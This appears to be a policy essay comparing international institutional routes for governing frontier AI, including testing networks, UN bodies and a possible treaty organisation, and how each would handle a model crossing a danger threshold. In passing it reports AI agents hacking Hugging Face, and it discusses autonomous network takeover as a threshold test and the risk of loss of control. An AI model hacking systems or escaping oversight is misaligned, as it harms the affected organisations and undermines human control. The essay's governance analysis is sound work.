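Some leaders want to create a new body. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. A 2025 appeal for international "red lines" on AI also asked that the parties to an agreement set up an independent body to oversee it, Gizmodo reported in *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*.

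A group of states would draft and sign a treaty, then wait for enough parliaments to ratify it. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission could hire staff and adopt the Network's test methods so the organisation could start work on its first day. Finally, members would pass laws to admit its inspectors. The treaty would need consent only from the states that ratify it, and would bind only them.

The World Health Organization is an encouraging precedent because it took over the work of older health bodies. States signed its constitution in July 1946, and it came into force in April 1948. In between, an interim commission ran the League of Nations' old health services and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic. The IAEA's statute came into force about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953. Two to four years therefore seems a fair guess for an AI treaty that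 governments want, and the models it covers could change greatly in that time.

A new organisation can fail if the most important states stay out. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. A new organisation might also weaken the institutes it was meant to build on. If it hired 50 testers from UK AISI, it could take nearly half of the institute's technical staff without gaining the institute's access to companies' models.

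### When a model crosses a threshold

To see how the routes differ in practice, suppose states have agreed to treat a model as dangerous if it can take over a certain simulated company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. An American developer tests an unreleased model, which succeeds in five out of ten attempts.

| | Enlarged UN forum | Divided work | New organisation |
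|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects it? | The developer, or American government testers | The developer, or American government testers | The developer, American testers, or international inspectors if the treaty admits them |
| Who confirms it? | A UN unit, using results that Washington shares | Two institutes from the Network | The organisation's own testers |
| Who convenes states? | The Secretary-General, under a new resolution | The UN or the G20 presidency, after a warning from the institutes | The organisation's director |
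| Who can require action? | The American government, or the Security Council if no permanent member vetoes it | The American government | The American government, with a treaty duty to act |

Detection hardly depends on whether governments expand one forum, divide the work or found a new body. Outsiders rarely see an unreleased model, so the developer usually knows first, and it has a reason not to test thoroughly if a positive result would delay the release. A national law requiring tests and reports would help in all three cases, as would protection for whistleblowers, to whom the Paris governments promised confidential channels.

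Somebody then has to repeat the test, because ten attempts prove little. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 40 per cent will succeed in at least half of ten attempts more than a third of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of reaching half falls to about 3 per cent. Two institutes could run those attempts if the developer let them, but a UN unit without access to the model could not. The institutes might disagree, for example if one gave the model more time and measured a success rate of 55 per cent while the other measured 45. The forums would need to agree beforehand whether one positive result is enough or a third institute decides. A new organisation could leave the decision to its own chief scientist or board.

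All three routes could allow a quick meeting if the rules specify when to call one. If states divide the work, the agreement should require that invitations go out automatically once a result is confirmed. Otherwise the country holding the G20 presidency, which might be the developer's home country, could decide that the matter can wait.

Governments may meet and still not act together. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020, but countries mostly managed the pandemic in their own ways.

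The power to require action is the hardest part of the example. Only the American government could order an American company to secure the model or stop using it, and only the Chinese government could give a Chinese company that order. A treaty would make a government's refusal to give such an order a breach, and its members could agree on penalties in advance. On the other two routes, governments would have to argue about penalties during the emergency.

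The developer might also act voluntarily. In the text on Government.nl, developers promise to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Its list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. None of this would help much if the developer had already published the model's weights, because other people could keep running their copies.

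### The dispute over centralising

Researchers were arguing about centralisation long before the September call. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes. They thought a single body would have more political power, avoid duplicated work and be easier for small countries to follow than many separate organisations. If well designed, it could also discourage forum shopping, in which a state takes its case to whichever organisation suits it best.

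However, they warned that a central institution can be slow and brittle. It would also face a trade-off between strict rules, which keep states out, and broad membership, which tends to weaken the rules. They did not think forum shopping was always harmful, since it lets states get around a stalled institution.

They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than the question of whether to centralise. A well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or were inadequate.

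Six years later there is evidence of both. Legislators in several places have copied the OECD's definition of AI, and the Paris signatories turned to the Network instead of creating another testing group. But no forum is required to act on another's findings, and WAICO and the American export programme now compete to supply the same poorer countries. The forums have become better at using each other's work, which helps with standards but does little in an emergency.

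Huw Roberts and three co-authors took a firmer position in *Global AI governance* (2024), a response to calls for ambitious new institutions. They argued that rivalry between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities would hold back any such plan. They recommended strengthening the existing "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Better coordination and more capacity across these institutions could reinforce each other, and a looser system could adapt as the technology changed.

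This is probably right for scientific advice, standards and training, where each forum can improve without waiting for the others. It is less convincing for verification. If rivalry stops the United States and China from accepting a new inspectorate, it will also stop them from giving an existing forum the same powers.

Komaitis wants to keep the first part of the September call, on testing and evaluation, but doubts the idea of a new institution. He draws on the internet's history, where separate organisations develop technical standards, distribute addresses and coordinate names, and none runs the whole network. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate responses, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected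 them.

For AI, Komaitis would similarly build up testing centres in many countries and make their work compatible. Test results from London should be comparable with those from Nairobi, and centres should share the vulnerabilities they find. Centres accredited to handle frontier models safely would get controlled access to them. He acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and sees this as a reason to spread expertise more widely.

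Two other proposals also lean towards a network of forums. Turbov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) argues that a distributed system is already emerging as different forums apply AI to shared problems without demanding uniform rules. Such cooperation can build trust, but it mostly concerns using AI, and limiting frontier AI is much more contentious. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) recommends developing solutions in small gatherings and scaling them up at larger ones. Under this approach, a network would be a first stage that could later lead to a more central body.

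### What networks cannot compel

Critics of the network model can reply that it has no way to compel disclosure or settle disputes. The Morris worm spread to thousands of machines, so anyone who ran one could study it. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, and even an excellent centre in Nairobi might never get access to it. Internet operators also have to follow the technical bodies' common standards to exchange traffic with each other, whereas an AI developer can ignore a testing network and carry on as before.

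The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows both the strength and the limits of a network. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the malicious software locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. Security companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information quickly and informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. But few new international rules followed, which the Chatham House paper attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or mechanisms ready.

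Komaitis's supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that national laws can compel disclosure, and that a central body would also need such laws to enter a laboratory. If every country with frontier developers required them to open their models to an accredited centre, a network could do much of the testing.

A network of national institutes has more difficulty with disputes between governments. If the American institute found a model safe and the British one found it dangerous, Britain could keep the model off its own market but could not make the United States reconsider. Nobody in the network could decide between them. A small panel of technical arbiters could settle some of these disputes without a large new organisation, but governments would have to promise in advance to follow its rulings, which would still require a treaty.

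### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better institutional designs alone will break the deadlock. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction. That could happen after a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis.

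In their account, four things decide whether a crisis produces lasting rules. People have to see it as a shared crisis, some authority has to be able to act with others' acceptance, and procedures for turning decisions into action have to exist already. The main actors' interests also have to stay aligned long enough to keep the reforms in place.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions unusually well. Every large economy had failing banks, experts broadly understood how the crisis spread, and finance ministries and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. An AI disaster might meet few of these conditions. If an American model shut down hospitals in southern Africa, the United States would suffer much less than the victims, and the developer could spend months arguing that a user was to blame.

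The record after disasters is also mixed. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 emergency began. But some progress on AI came in 2026 without a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and within three months there was a September call, a UN brief on the incident, and a promise by the United States and China to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of these created a central body, but they suggest that a serious warning can be enough for smaller steps.

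Preparation probably matters more than the exact theory of crises. States adopted the nuclear notification convention only five months after Chernobyl, partly because IAEA experts had published guidelines on the subject the year before, and negotiators could start from those. For AI, Chatham House recommends off-the-shelf treaties, expert networks and diplomatic back-channels. Each of the six forums could have something of this kind ready:

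- The members of the Network could agree on tests for a few dangerous capabilities and rehearse having two institutes test the same model within days. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give the institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, and the money to use them.
- The UN could keep a draft treaty on file and a group of Panel members on call. The two months that the Panel needed for its brief on the July hack would be too long in an emergency.
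- The OECD could finish a definition of a serious AI incident and a short reporting form, which governments could put into law straight away.
- Switzerland could use the Geneva summit to get governments to name emergency contacts, and to agree how many of them it takes to call a meeting of ministers before the next summit.
- WAICO could translate safety warnings for its members and ask China for a contact at each leading Chinese developer, once it has staff.
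- G20 officials could draft a mandate for an enlarged group of testers, so that leaders could approve it at an emergency meeting as they approved the Financial Stability Board in 2009.

Countries that take no part in this drafting may still be affected by the result. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries suffered from the 2008 financial crisis but had little influence on the rules that followed. Publishing the drafts early would give countries outside the process time to object. The drafts should also come in separate parts, because governments will need different powers to deal with a hacking AI agent than with an engineered virus, and nobody knows which will come first.
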